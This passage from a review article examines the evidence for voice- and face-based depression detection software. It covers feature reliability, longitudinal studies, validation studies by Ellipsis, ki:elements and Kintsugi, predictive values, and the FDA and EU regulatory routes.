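| Feng et al. | 40 healthy young adults | Twice, 2 to 3 days apart | Half of 56 features reached moderate reliability |
| Barnett et al. | 46 healthy people | Twice, 3 to 6 months apart | Half of the features reached moderate reliability |
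| Stegmann et al. | 22 healthy people, 96 with neurological disease | Daily for a week, or about a week apart | Common features fell well below acceptable limits for clinical use |
| Pierce et al. | 45 healthy women | Three times a day for a week | Voices changed over the day but not across the week |

Pierce's participants had worse voices in the morning, possibly because they had been lying down and had barely spoken yet. A patient who records in the evening one month and on waking the next could therefore seem to have got worse. Tiredness, thirst, the menstrual cycle and medication can also alter a voice. Most of these studies did not report details such as the time of day or the acoustics of the room, so some of the variation may come from the recording conditions. In their own study, Cummins, White and colleagues recorded 28 healthy people three times in one day and again 8 to 11 weeks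 later, and 25 others on three days in one week. They used five devices at once. They have not yet reported how much the voices varied.

Reliability differs greatly between features. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, ICCs ranged from −0.06 to 0.97. Pitch was the only feature to reach 0.75 from a single sample. Pause duration stayed below 0.50 in two of the three tasks, even when the researchers averaged two samples. Reliability also varies with the recording situation. *Validating Biobehavioral Technologies for Use in Clinical Psychiatry* reports ICCs mostly above 0.80 for vocal features within interviews, but uniformly low ICCs for recordings from daily life.

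These results complicate depression monitoring. Average pitch is very repeatable because it mostly reflects a person's anatomy, but it hardly differs between depressed and comparison speakers. Pauses have a better-supported link to depression, but a single recording gives an unreliable estimate of them. A low ICC can also reflect real changes in the speaker, so researchers need to know whether symptoms stayed the same between recordings.

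*Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows that speech measures can be highly repeatable without tracking changes in a person's symptoms. The researchers analysed 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length, each averaged over many words, agreed almost perfectly between separate sets of recordings from the same person (0.975 to 0.980). But the correlations between each person's daily speech and their post-traumatic stress symptoms on the same day were between −0.03 and 0.04.

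The result does not rule out all vocal monitoring of depression, because the daily ratings did not measure depression and the four features did not include pauses. For these features, the within-person estimates are precise enough to exclude correlations above about 0.07. The comparison of early with late recordings is less conclusive, because it does not exclude correlations of up to about 0.23.

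### Longitudinal studies of speech

Let yᵢₜ be person i's questionnaire score at time t, xᵢₜ a speech feature such as speaking rate, and x̄ᵢ that person's average for the feature. Researchers can separate differences between people from changes within them with this model:

yᵢₜ = a + B x̄ᵢ + W (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

B describes how scores differ between habitually fast and slow speakers. W describes how one person's score changes when they speak faster or slower than usual, and monitoring depends on W. The other terms are a constant a, a personal offset uᵢ and the remaining error eᵢₜ.

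The largest clinical study of remotely recorded speech, *Multilingual markers of depression in remotely collected speech samples* (Cummins, Dineley and colleagues, 2023), does not isolate W. It analysed speech from 461 of the 585 people with a history of major depression who could record themselves on their phones in RADAR-MDD, the monitoring study in London, Barcelona and the Netherlands. They could do so every two weeks for up to 18 months. Besides the free-speech task and PHQ-8 described earlier, they read part of "The North Wind and the Sun" aloud.

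People with more severe symptoms read more slowly and more quietly in all three languages. The table gives the difference in PHQ-8 score that went with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature:

| Feature | UK | Netherlands | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.27 |
| Loudness | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.34 |

All six 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude zero, and agreement across three languages makes a chance finding unlikely. But each difference is less than half a point, so neither feature could identify a five-point change in one patient. The results for pauses were weaker than in earlier studies. Longer pauses in free speech were associated with higher scores only in the UK, and pause rate was not associated with scores anywhere.

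Cummins and colleagues used a model with a separate offset for each person but a single coefficient for each feature, which mixes differences between people with changes within a person. They acknowledge that their results describe the cohort and may provide little information about changes in an individual.

In *Towards the Objective Characterisation of Major Depressive Disorder Using Speech Data*, Lewis, Fedor and colleagues (2025) examined changes within individuals. They collected 3,374 recordings from 71 patients with major depression over 12 weeks of daily measurements. Patients spoke more slowly than usual on days when their depression was worse. This is better evidence for monitoring than a comparison between people, but a statistically significant association across 71 patients can still be too weak to interpret one patient's recording.

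Emden, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech*, tried to predict individual changes from 3,151 weekly voice diaries by 284 German speakers, 128 of whom had a current or past diagnosis of major depression. Their best model used the words spoken and had an average error of 4.37 points on the Beck inventory, compared with 5.54 for the best model based on sound alone and 6.24 for a simple baseline. For people with at least ten diaries, the researchers also trained personal models to predict the change from one week to the next. These models detected a worsening of 3 or 5 points barely better than chance, and did modestly better at 7 points.

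Emden and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the approach to flag deteriorations of 7 to 10 points, although their modest result at 7 points gives little support for this. Text-based methods had similar trouble in *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a benchmark of counselling dialogues, where none of five methods estimated change better than assuming no change.

Some of these failures are due to questionnaire error, which is about 3.8 points for the difference between two PHQ-8 scores. If true changes had a standard deviation of 4 points, even a system that measured them perfectly would correlate at only 0.72 with the recorded changes. If true changes had a standard deviation of 2 points, as they might from one week to the next, the correlation would be 0.46. Studies need patients whose condition changes substantially, or several questionnaires around each time point.

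### Rapid change during treatment

Sleep deprivation therapy can produce a large improvement in depression within about 36 hours. For *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression* (2024), Hartnagel, Emden and colleagues asked 30 inpatients to film themselves two or three times a day before, during and after this treatment, for up to 26 days. They analysed 89 speech features in 710 recordings from 22 of the patients.

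The results depended on whether the training data included recordings of the same patient. When the researchers tested the model on new patients, R² (the share of the variance in scores that a model explains) was below zero, so the estimates were worse than always guessing the mean. When they trained on every other recording from each patient and tested on the rest, the best model reached an R² of 0.34.

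Hartnagel and colleagues take this as support for personalised models, but an R² of 0.34 is not evidence that the model tracked change. Stable differences between patients accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in scores, so a model that identified each patient by voice and always predicted that patient's average could reach an R² of about 0.47 without detecting any change. Neighbouring recordings were often only hours apart, so the patient's mood may have changed little between them. A fair test would compare the model's accuracy with that of predicting each patient's average score and that of repeating their most recent questionnaire score.

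### Repeated recordings of the face

Apart from the clinical interviews described at the start, few studies have followed facial movement in the same people over time. MoodCapture collected repeated photographs, but its main tests did not measure whether models tracked changes in one person.

The largest recent study is *Identifying Vocal and Facial Biomarkers of Depression in Large-Scale Remote Recordings* (Hidalgo Julia, Lewis and colleagues, 2025). Its 954 depressed participants used a phone app for four weeks, with a follow-up after three months. An animated character asked them to spend 90 seconds describing an emotional experience from the past day. The study collected 4,875 audio-video recordings, about five per person, and six PHQ-8 scores for each participant. Smile-related action units, speech timing and voice quality were associated with severity.

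Hidalgo Julia and colleagues also report accurate severity estimates from mixed-effects machine learning models. These models can give each person a separate offset based on that person's other scores, which alone can make the estimates accurate. The association with smiling is promising, but it does not establish that a camera can detect one person's recovery.

### The VOICE-DEP design

Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain and colleagues (2026), in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol*, describe a study in Spain that aims to measure change from the outset. It will record 25 patients with moderate or severe depression at five monthly visits and 50 healthy people once, for a total of 175 recordings. Several features of the design address the problems above:

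- Researchers use the same model of microphone throughout, at most 20 centimetres from the mouth, in a quiet hospital room.
- They try to see each patient at a similar time of day, and note the time when they cannot.
- At every visit, a clinician rates the patient on the MADRS and the patient fills in the PHQ-9.
- The analysis relates changes in speech to changes in these scores, and takes account of changes in treatment where possible.
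- All recordings from one person go into either the training set or the test set.

The study is a pilot with only 25 patients. If each patient contributed one change in speech and one change in score, the true correlation would have to be about 0.53 for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The healthy participants attend only once, so the study cannot show how much a voice changes over four months in people who stay well. It also cannot measure repeat error cleanly, because the patients' visits are a month apart and their symptoms could change in that time. A second recording within a few days would help to measure that error.

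MADRS raters take the patient's voice into account, so their ratings are not independent of the speech measurements. The patient's own PHQ-9 answers provide a partial check. Recruitment began in May 2026, and the researchers plan to report results in September 2028.

### Personal baselines

A personal baseline is a set of earlier recordings against which the software compares a patient's new ones. It removes the constant offset, and averaging several recordings also reduces repeat error. If the baseline contains k recordings and the new measurement averages m, the smallest detectable change becomes:

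SDC = 1.96 × SEM × √(1/k + 1/m)

With a repeat error of 2 points, the results are:

| Baseline recordings | New recordings | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.5 points |
| 4 | 1 | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 points |

These figures assume that the errors in different recordings are independent, but a week-long cold or a change of phone would violate that assumption. Averaging also takes time. Four new weekly recordings take about a month to collect, and a relapse could develop during that month.

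Developers can also adapt the model itself to each patient. Hartnagel and colleagues cite a two-week study of 30 patients in which personalisation raised the correlation between predicted and reported mood from 0.61 to 0.79. In a subset of RADAR-MDD, personalisation also improved the classification of people's depression severity as high or low. Both gains could come partly from learning each person's usual level of mood or severity.

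A model adapted to one patient needs recordings with questionnaire scores from when the patient was well and when they were ill. Someone who starts using the software during a depressive episode can supply only data from the illness, and the software may treat that state as normal. Hartnagel and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adjusting it as the patient's data arrive, but their general models failed on new patients.

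Many people also stop recording before they have a useful baseline. In Emden and colleagues' study, the median participant contributed only two diaries, though one contributed 282. In RADAR-MDD, 21 per cent of participants provided no repeated recordings for either speech task, and those in the reading analysis averaged 16 recordings, about half the typical number of opportunities. *Remote Assessment of Disease and Relapse in Major Depressive Disorder (RADAR-MDD)* (Matcham, Leightley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20.2 per cent of the 623 people in the whole study withdrew early, and that only 110 had more than half of their data across all types.

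Data also go missing when people are assessed at clinic visits. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* followed 92 outpatients in Seoul, of whom 72 per cent attended after two months and 47 per cent after a year. In RADAR-MDD, depression severity at the start was not associated with how much data people provided, but people may still have stopped recording when they got worse. If they did, the software would have the fewest recordings from the weeks when a clinic most needed them.

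## From accurate estimates to clinical validity

Even if patients keep recording themselves and the software detects real changes in how severe their depression is, their care may stay the same. Regulators and researchers therefore ask for several kinds of evidence about medical software, and low error on a benchmark is only a small part of it.

### Three levels of evidence

Analytical validation is evidence that software measures its input correctly and repeatably. For example, a voice tool should detect pauses accurately and give nearly the same estimate when two phones record the same speech. Clinical validation is evidence that the output reflects a person's clinical state in the intended population and setting. Clinical utility is evidence that using the output improves decisions or outcomes.

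The first two terms come from established frameworks. The V3 framework, which the Digital Medicine Society published in 2020 for measurements from phones and wearable sensors, adds an earlier step called verification, which checks the sensor itself, such as whether a microphone registers loudness correctly. The 2017 guidance on medical software from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, starts with whether the output has a valid link with the disease. Neither framework has a separate step for clinical utility, so a developer can complete either one without showing that any patient benefits.

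Software can pass the first two levels and fail the third, as an invented example shows. A clinic's software gives stable results on every phone, and 30 per cent of the people it flags turn out to have depression, as its developers predicted. The clinic has time for 50 full assessments a month. Its doctors fill those places with patients who worry them, and 25 of the 50 have depression. If the clinic gives the places to people the software flags instead, it will find only 15 people with depression.

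The software is as accurate as promised, yet ten fewer people a month get a diagnosis. An accuracy study would not detect this problem because it compares the software with a reference standard, not with the doctors' existing judgement. The same software might help if doctors used it only for patients they were unsure about. Its utility therefore depends partly on how a clinic uses it.

### What a sound study needs

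Two recent guidelines list what researchers should report. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. The table connects them to the main features of a sound clinical validation study:

| A sound study | What can go wrong otherwise | What the guidelines ask researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the intended use beforehand | Developers can pick the use that makes the results look best | Both: the intended use and its place in care |
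| Enrols consecutive patients | Clear cases and healthy volunteers make the task too easy | STARD-AI: whether participants were consecutive, random or a convenience sample |
| Uses an independent reference standard, with assessors who don't know the software's output | The software gets credit for reproducing a questionnaire's errors | Both: the choice of reference standard and any blinding |
| Locks the model and its thresholds | Adjusting them to the test data inflates accuracy | STARD-AI: which thresholds were set in advance; TRIPOD+AI: any updating of the model |
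| Tests at new sites | The model may depend on local equipment or patients | TRIPOD+AI: differences between the development and evaluation data |
| Counts unusable recordings | The accuracy applies only to the easier recordings | STARD-AI: how missing and indeterminate results were handled |
| Reports calibration by group | Overestimates in one group can cancel underestimates in another | TRIPOD+AI: calibration, and performance in key groups |

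These guidelines govern reporting, so a study can follow them and still be weak. Researchers who recruit volunteers through advertisements comply by saying so.

Enrolling consecutive patients makes a study expensive because many patients are needed to include enough with depression. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have depression, 1,000 consecutive patients include only about 100 who have it. If the software detects 75 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends about 8.5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup with 25 depressed people and the same sensitivity, the interval extends about 17 points either way.

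The researchers would also need 1,000 diagnostic interviews. They can reduce that number by interviewing everyone the software flags and a random sample of the others, then weighting that sample to represent the whole unflagged group. They cannot leave out the unflagged group, because it contains all the missed cases.

### Case-management calls at Highmark Health

Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested software on phone calls that were not arranged for research. Between January 2019 and January 2023, case managers at Highmark Health, a US health insurer and care provider, spoke with members by phone. During each call, the case manager read out the PHQ-9. The researchers removed that part, and the software estimated the PHQ-8 total from the rest of the call. The team included researchers from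 Highmark and from Ellipsis Health, which developed the software.

The calls came from 44 states and 46 case managers, with a different member on each call. Ellipsis refined its model on about two-thirds of the calls, then had to report its estimates for the rest before seeing their scores.

| | Development set | Blind set |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,336 | 671 |
| Mean PHQ-8 score (SD) | 10.5 (6.1) | 10.9 (6.0) |
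| Mean absolute error | 3.91 | 4.06 |
| Concordance correlation | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The concordance correlation coefficient measures how closely the estimates match the recorded scores. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between them, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means, then:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The coefficient falls if the estimates are too high on average or too tightly bunched, but neither problem affects ordinary correlation.

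Accuracy hardly dropped on the blind set, which is good evidence that Ellipsis had not fitted its model to chance patterns in the development calls. The software's average error of 4.06 points was only 15 to 20 per cent lower than the error from always guessing the mean, which would be about 4.8 to 5 points with a standard deviation of 6.0, depending on the shape of the distribution. Karlin and colleagues nonetheless describe the performance as strong. The software was better at ranking people, with an area under the curve between 0.79 and 0.83 for separating members above and below PHQ-8 cut-offs of 5, 10, 15 and 20.

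These results do not show how much the voice contributed. The software combines an acoustic model with a language model, and the language model's input included the case manager's words as well as the member's. Annotators had removed the passages containing the questionnaire, but a case manager who has heard worrying answers may then offer a referral or ask about safety, and those remarks could still be in the transcript. Relying on them would be the same kind of shortcut as relying on Ellie's follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ. Researchers could test for this by using only the part of each call before the questionnaire.

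The random split may have created another shortcut. About a third of the case managers completed 20 or more calls, so many probably appear in both the training and test sets. If some handled more severe cases than others, the language model could have gained accuracy by recognising how they talk. A test on another insurer's calls would rule this out and show whether the software works at a new site.

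The reference standard was the PHQ-9, the same questionnaire Ellipsis had used to train its model. The comparison was blind, because the software's estimates were produced later and the case managers could not have known them. But it was not independent, because any bias in how members answer the PHQ-9 affects both the training and the test.

The results also leave out 619 of the 2,626 recorded calls. Of these, 543 lacked complete answers to the questionnaire, and the researchers excluded the other 76 for reasons that included voicemail, extra speakers and failures to separate the two voices. A system in regular use would also receive such recordings, and would have to return an estimate or withhold one. The members included in the results had an average score above the screening cut-off of 10, so they were far more depressed than typical patients in general practice.

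Karlin and colleagues report that the software maintained its performance across age groups, sexes and four levels of social vulnerability, with concordance coefficients from 0.44 to 0.61. This range is fairly wide, and the coefficient does not indicate the direction of the errors. Two groups could both have a coefficient of 0.5 even if the software overestimated severity in one and underestimated it in the other. A clinic would need to know the average error in each group, in PHQ-8 points.

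### Two psychiatric clinics in Germany

The Highmark study was large but had no new site. Menne and colleagues ran a smaller study that tested their Aachen model at a new site, Oldenburg, where its area under the curve was only 0.63, compared with 0.93 in their earlier Aachen study. The team included researchers from ki:elements, a speech-analysis company in Saarbrücken, so it deserves credit for publishing the much weaker result.

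The abstract describes the transfer as modest but above chance. With only 20 patients and 19 healthy people in Oldenburg, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that result is roughly 0.45 to 0.81. The interval includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the study does not establish that the model did better than chance at the second clinic.

The study's task was also easier than screening, because it compared diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers and left out the people a clinic finds hardest to classify, such as those with mild symptoms, anxiety or a physical illness that causes tiredness. Even so, the model flagged 13 of the 19 healthy people. If its error rates were the same in a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom were depressed, it would flag about 95 of the depressed patients and 616 of the others, so only 13 per cent of the people it flagged would have depression.

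Menne and colleagues acknowledge that speech classifiers are less accurate than established questionnaires, and suggest combining the two. Combining them would be worthwhile if speech adds information that the questionnaire lacks. A study could test this better with people whose questionnaire scores leave the diagnosis in doubt than with diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers, because the questionnaire alone already separates most patients from volunteers.

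### Kintsugi's pivotal study

On paper, Kintsugi's pivotal study has the best reference standard of the three. A pivotal study is the main study a company uses to support an application to a regulator. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a prospective study of up to 1,000 English-speaking adults in the United States. The study would compare the software's output with a clinician's diagnosis from the SCID-5. Kintsugi, the sponsor, described the study as double-blind.

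The company trained its models on questionnaire scores, so using the SCID-5 interview tests them against a different measure. A model that had only learned how people fill in questionnaires would be less accurate when tested against interview diagnoses. The retest studies discussed earlier found that diagnoses also contain errors, but they are less likely to be the errors found in questionnaire scores.

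Kintsugi also specified the intended use in advance. According to Tundra Space's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, a later copy of the entry, the software is meant to detect vocal signs of a moderate or severe depressive episode in adults aged 22 or older. Care providers licensed to screen for depression would use it alongside their standard assessments. Decentrialz's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* lists predictive values and subgroup analyses among the planned outcomes.

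The participants were a less good match for that use. Everyone had to report some disruption to daily life, such as missed appointments or poor concentration. People like this are more likely to be depressed than ordinary patients, and those without depression may be harder to distinguish from those with it. The study also excluded people with:

- a history of stroke, dementia or traumatic brain injury
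- a neurological disease, such as Parkinson's or multiple sclerosis, that affects their ability to speak or use a computer
- a voice disorder that affects speech, including laryngitis
- a history of heavy smoking, meaning more than 20 cigarettes a day.

Many of these conditions change the voice, and some also raise the risk of depression. The stated use does not exclude patients who have them, so a clinic would have had no evidence on how the software performed for these patients. The main endpoint also leaves out people who get no result.

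An earlier pilot study, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Study*, had another design problem: the software analysed audio from participants' SCID interviews with a psychiatrist. In a SCID, the interviewer asks further questions when someone reports symptoms, so depressed people spend more of the interview talking about painful subjects. Their voices may reflect the subject as well as the illness. In a clinic, the software would analyse ordinary conversation.

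Kintsugi has not published results from the pivotal study. In its slides of November 2025, the company says the study validated the software but gives no accuracy figures. Tundra Space still lists the study as recruiting, with a planned completion date of November 2025 and no update since April 2025. The number of participants is therefore also unknown.

| | Highmark and Ellipsis | Two German clinics | Kintsugi's pivotal study |
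|---|---|---|---|
| People | 671 in the blind set | 39 at the new clinic | Up to 1,000 planned |
| Speech | Case-management calls | Positive and negative stories | Recorded remotely on people's own devices |
| Reference standard | PHQ-8 from the same call | Diagnosis of depression | SCID-5 interview |
| Company involved | Ellipsis Health | ki:elements | Kintsugi |
| Main result | Average error of 4.06 points | AUC of 0.63 | Not published |
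| Main gap | No independent reference or new site | Very few people, no uncertain cases | No results |

### Predictive values at 10 per cent prevalence

The best-known accuracy figures for Kintsugi's software are from the earlier study by Mazur and colleagues, which used the PHQ-9 as its reference. These are a sensitivity of 71 per cent and a specificity of 74 per cent. A doctor with a result in hand needs different figures. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share with a negative result who don't. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p:

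PPV = Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

NPV = Sp × (1 − p) / [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition and that everyone gets a definite result:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 71 | 234 | 305 |
| Negative result | 29 | 666 | 695 |

The positive predictive value is 71/305, or 23 per cent, so about three in four positive results would be false alarms. The negative predictive value is 666/695, or 96 per cent, largely because 90 per cent of the patients don't have the condition. A negative result lowers a patient's risk from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. A PHQ-9 with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent.

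The same software gives very different predictive values in other settings:

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 96% |
| 30% | 54% | 86% |

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is optimistic. Both often change with the mix of patients, because severe cases are easier to detect than mild ones.

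### Kintsugi's path through the FDA

Kintsugi sought authorisation through the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for novel, lower-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. Kintsugi lists four one-hour meetings with the agency before its planned application:

| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Use of the De Novo pathway, choice of reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use, reference standard, pilot results, design of the pivotal study |
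| 2024 | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, statistical analysis plan, how to settle diagnoses |
| 2025 | Design of studies on clinical utility, precision and human factors |

Discussion of the reference standard took up part of two meetings, which suggests how hard it is to choose one for depression. Clinical utility was not discussed until the fourth year, when the study to assess it was still being designed.

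Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever applied. In its November 2025 slides, the company mentions the pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", as if the submission already existed. But the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), which covers the same presentation, calls the submission "upcoming". The company closed three months later. In the closure letter, Chang writes that Kintsugi "navigated the rigorous path" of the De Novo process but "may not have reached the finish line".

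Later reports make it less clear whether Kintsugi applied for FDA clearance. Nico's newsletter article, *4 Years in Limbo*, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, which could suggest that an application was pending. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, for which Hart interviewed Chang, reports that the company ran out of money "waiting for its final submission". *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi never filed.

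The FDA's summary shows that Kintsugi had not yet applied to the agency in November 2025. Neither the company's letter nor the FDA's documents mention a later application, so Kintsugi probably never filed one. There is also no sign of a refusal, which would have required an application. "Failed to get FDA clearance" is therefore true but misleading, because it suggests that the FDA assessed the evidence and found it inadequate.

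Chang blames the closure partly on the time spent explaining AI to the regulator and on federal government shutdowns. Innolitics puts the regulatory spending at $16 million, a high cost for a small company, and Nico reports that Kintsugi needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. But the pivotal study began only in March 2025, three years after the first meeting. Without internal records, outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was due to slow FDA feedback and how much to developing a model and a study good enough to submit.

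### The open release

When Kintsugi closed in February 2026, it released its models, methods and earlier research for anyone to use. Chang does not list the pivotal results among the released material. According to the documentation for the released *Depression–Anxiety Model*, the study by Mazur and colleagues tested a predecessor, so the figures of 71 and 74 per cent apply to that earlier software.

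*Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* reports using about 863 hours of speech from 35,000 people for training and evaluation, or roughly a minute and a half per person. It describes the model as "clinical-grade" but warns that performance may get worse in noise or outside controlled recording conditions. The intended uses include continuous monitoring, which requires evidence from repeated recordings of the same people. The model's "no depression" category covers PHQ-9 scores up to 9, so it includes everyone in the conventional mild band.

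Kintsugi kept the recordings private but published the model's scores for its validation and test sets, along with questionnaire totals and demographic data. Outside researchers can use these to check calibration by group and to see how accuracy changes with the share of results withheld. They cannot check whether the model relies on background noise, because that requires the audio.

A company could also build a product on the model, but it would have to produce much of the evidence itself. The speech researcher Nicholas Cummins told Hart that open releases often lack the "paper trail" on training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. Hart also suggests that employers or insurers could use the model to screen people without medicine's usual safeguards. Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk, because the organisations most tempted to misuse the model face the highest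 barriers to deploying it.

### Rules in the United States

Whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. For the November 2025 meeting, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Software that estimates depression severity to help a clinician make a diagnosis fits this definition, but an app that offers general encouragement may not. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk functions that fall between these two.

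US law also exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but not software that analyses a signal from a "signal acquisition system". A voice recording is probably such a signal, so a developer who calls a voice tool "decision support" would still have good reason to ask the FDA whether the exemption applies.

At the 2025 meeting, FDA staff said they assess diagnostic software for mental health by its role in diagnosis, the setting, the data behind it and how the user is involved. The risks they listed include wrong outputs, misinterpretation and delays in recognising a crisis. The authorised products given as examples in the FDA summary help assess ADHD and diagnose autism, and none are for depression.

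No voice or face tool for depression is known to have FDA authorisation as of December 2026. Kintsugi chose the De Novo pathway, which also suggests that no equivalent product existed when it planned its application. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. This does not rule out an authorised voice tool, because software that outputs a severity score need not be generative.

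Companies nevertheless offer such tools. Canary Speech (2026) describes a voice model, available in the United States, that helps clinicians screen adults for major depression and generalised anxiety. Its entry in a public registry lists compliance with a health privacy law and certificates for information security and AI management under "Regulatory Approval". None of these is an FDA authorisation or evidence that the software detects depression.

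The rules for AI devices are still changing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for views on risk, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. A discussion paper creates no new obligations, and it is unclear how far any later rules would apply to software that only produces a score.

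One dispute is about how much evidence companies should provide before sale. Innolitics argues for a small study before sale and continuous evidence afterwards, because real use can reveal failures in new populations that a single study would miss. It also argues that keeping a useful screening tool off the market leaves some patients undetected. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells regulatory advice to device companies, but both points are reasonable.

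At the FDA's meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view, warning that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. He wanted it to examine possible changes in performance before authorisation. Diana Zuckerman of the NCHR, a health research organisation, called for randomised trials and doubted that an understaffed agency could track products that change often. Both were talking about generative AI, but their arguments also apply to voice screening.

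Like drift monitoring, evidence from ordinary use cannot reveal missed cases if clinics assess only the people a tool flags. Monitoring after sale can therefore replace an initial accuracy study only if clinics also fully assess some of the patients the tool clears.

Another complaint is that the FDA makes companies freeze models they could keep improving. The agency partly addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Companies still need to freeze the model during the accuracy study, because otherwise the published figures would combine results from different versions.

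### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for diagnosing or monitoring a disease. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs to class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell it. A higher class applies if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death, so a maker of depression software would have to consider the risk of suicide.

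A CE mark may also be based on older rules, which let makers certify much medical software themselves. Some of these products can stay on sale until the end of 2028 under transitional provisions, if they do not change significantly. A hospital that sees a CE mark on a voice tool should therefore check the product's class, its stated purpose and whether a notified body assessed it. The CE and FDA systems are separate, so some voice tools may have a CE mark even if none has FDA authorisation.

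The EU's AI Act adds further duties for AI in devices that need outside assessment, including requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Since February 2025, however, the act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who wanted to analyse staff voices for signs of low mood would have to show that the purpose was medical, or that the software did not infer emotions as the act defines them.

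### A severity measure for drug trials

Drug trials offer a different route to official acceptance. In antidepressant trials, raters interview participants repeatedly, and differences between raters can hide the drug's effect. The company Deliberate AI has developed a measure that estimates the severity of depression and anxiety from recordings of people's voices and faces. In January 2024, the FDA accepted it into ISTAND (Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs), a programme for new kinds of drug development tools.

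Acceptance is the first of three stages. The developer next submits a plan for validating the measure and then a full package of evidence, and the FDA decides whether to qualify it. If the measure is qualified, drug companies can use it for a stated purpose without justifying it again in every trial. Deliberate AI's measure is not known to have been qualified, and its acceptance does not mean the FDA has found it accurate.

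Qualification would also not authorise the measure for patient care. A drug trial compares group averages, in which random errors largely cancel out, whereas a clinician makes decisions about individual patients. A measure could therefore be precise enough for trials but too imprecise for treatment decisions.

### Effects on care

Claims that voice tools improve care rest on weak evidence. In a case study on a Kintsugi slide, the mental health platform Dreavita reported earlier detection, better compliance with care plans and a 19-fold return on investment. The slide does not give the number of patients or describe a comparison group, so the improvements could have come from other changes at the platform or from extra attention to the patients.

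No known randomised trial has tested whether a voice or face tool for depression improves patients' care or symptoms. Trials of questionnaires suggest that such improvements are hard to achieve. The German GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial, published in 2024, randomly assigned 1,030 general practice patients with PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more to three groups. In the first group nobody received the result, in the second only the doctor did, and in the third both doctor and patient did. After six months, depression severity did not differ significantly between the groups.

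Software that reproduced the PHQ-9 perfectly would have given those doctors the same information, so it would probably have had no more effect. The trial does not rule out a benefit from screening. Everyone in it completed the questionnaire, which may have prompted some people to seek help. Results might also be better where a positive screen leads directly to treatment. A voice tool could reach people who never fill in a questionnaire, although the benefit would depend on what happened after the result.

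Health insurers often want evidence of this kind before they pay for a product. Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorised digital treatments but filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, with reported revenue of $12.7 million against expenses of $136 million. The consultancy Innolitics blames a circular problem in which companies need authorisation to collect evidence from ordinary care, but need that evidence to earn the money to collect it. Developers of screening software can avoid part of this problem by running a trial before authorisation, with clinicians using the tool under research supervision, but the trial still needs funding.
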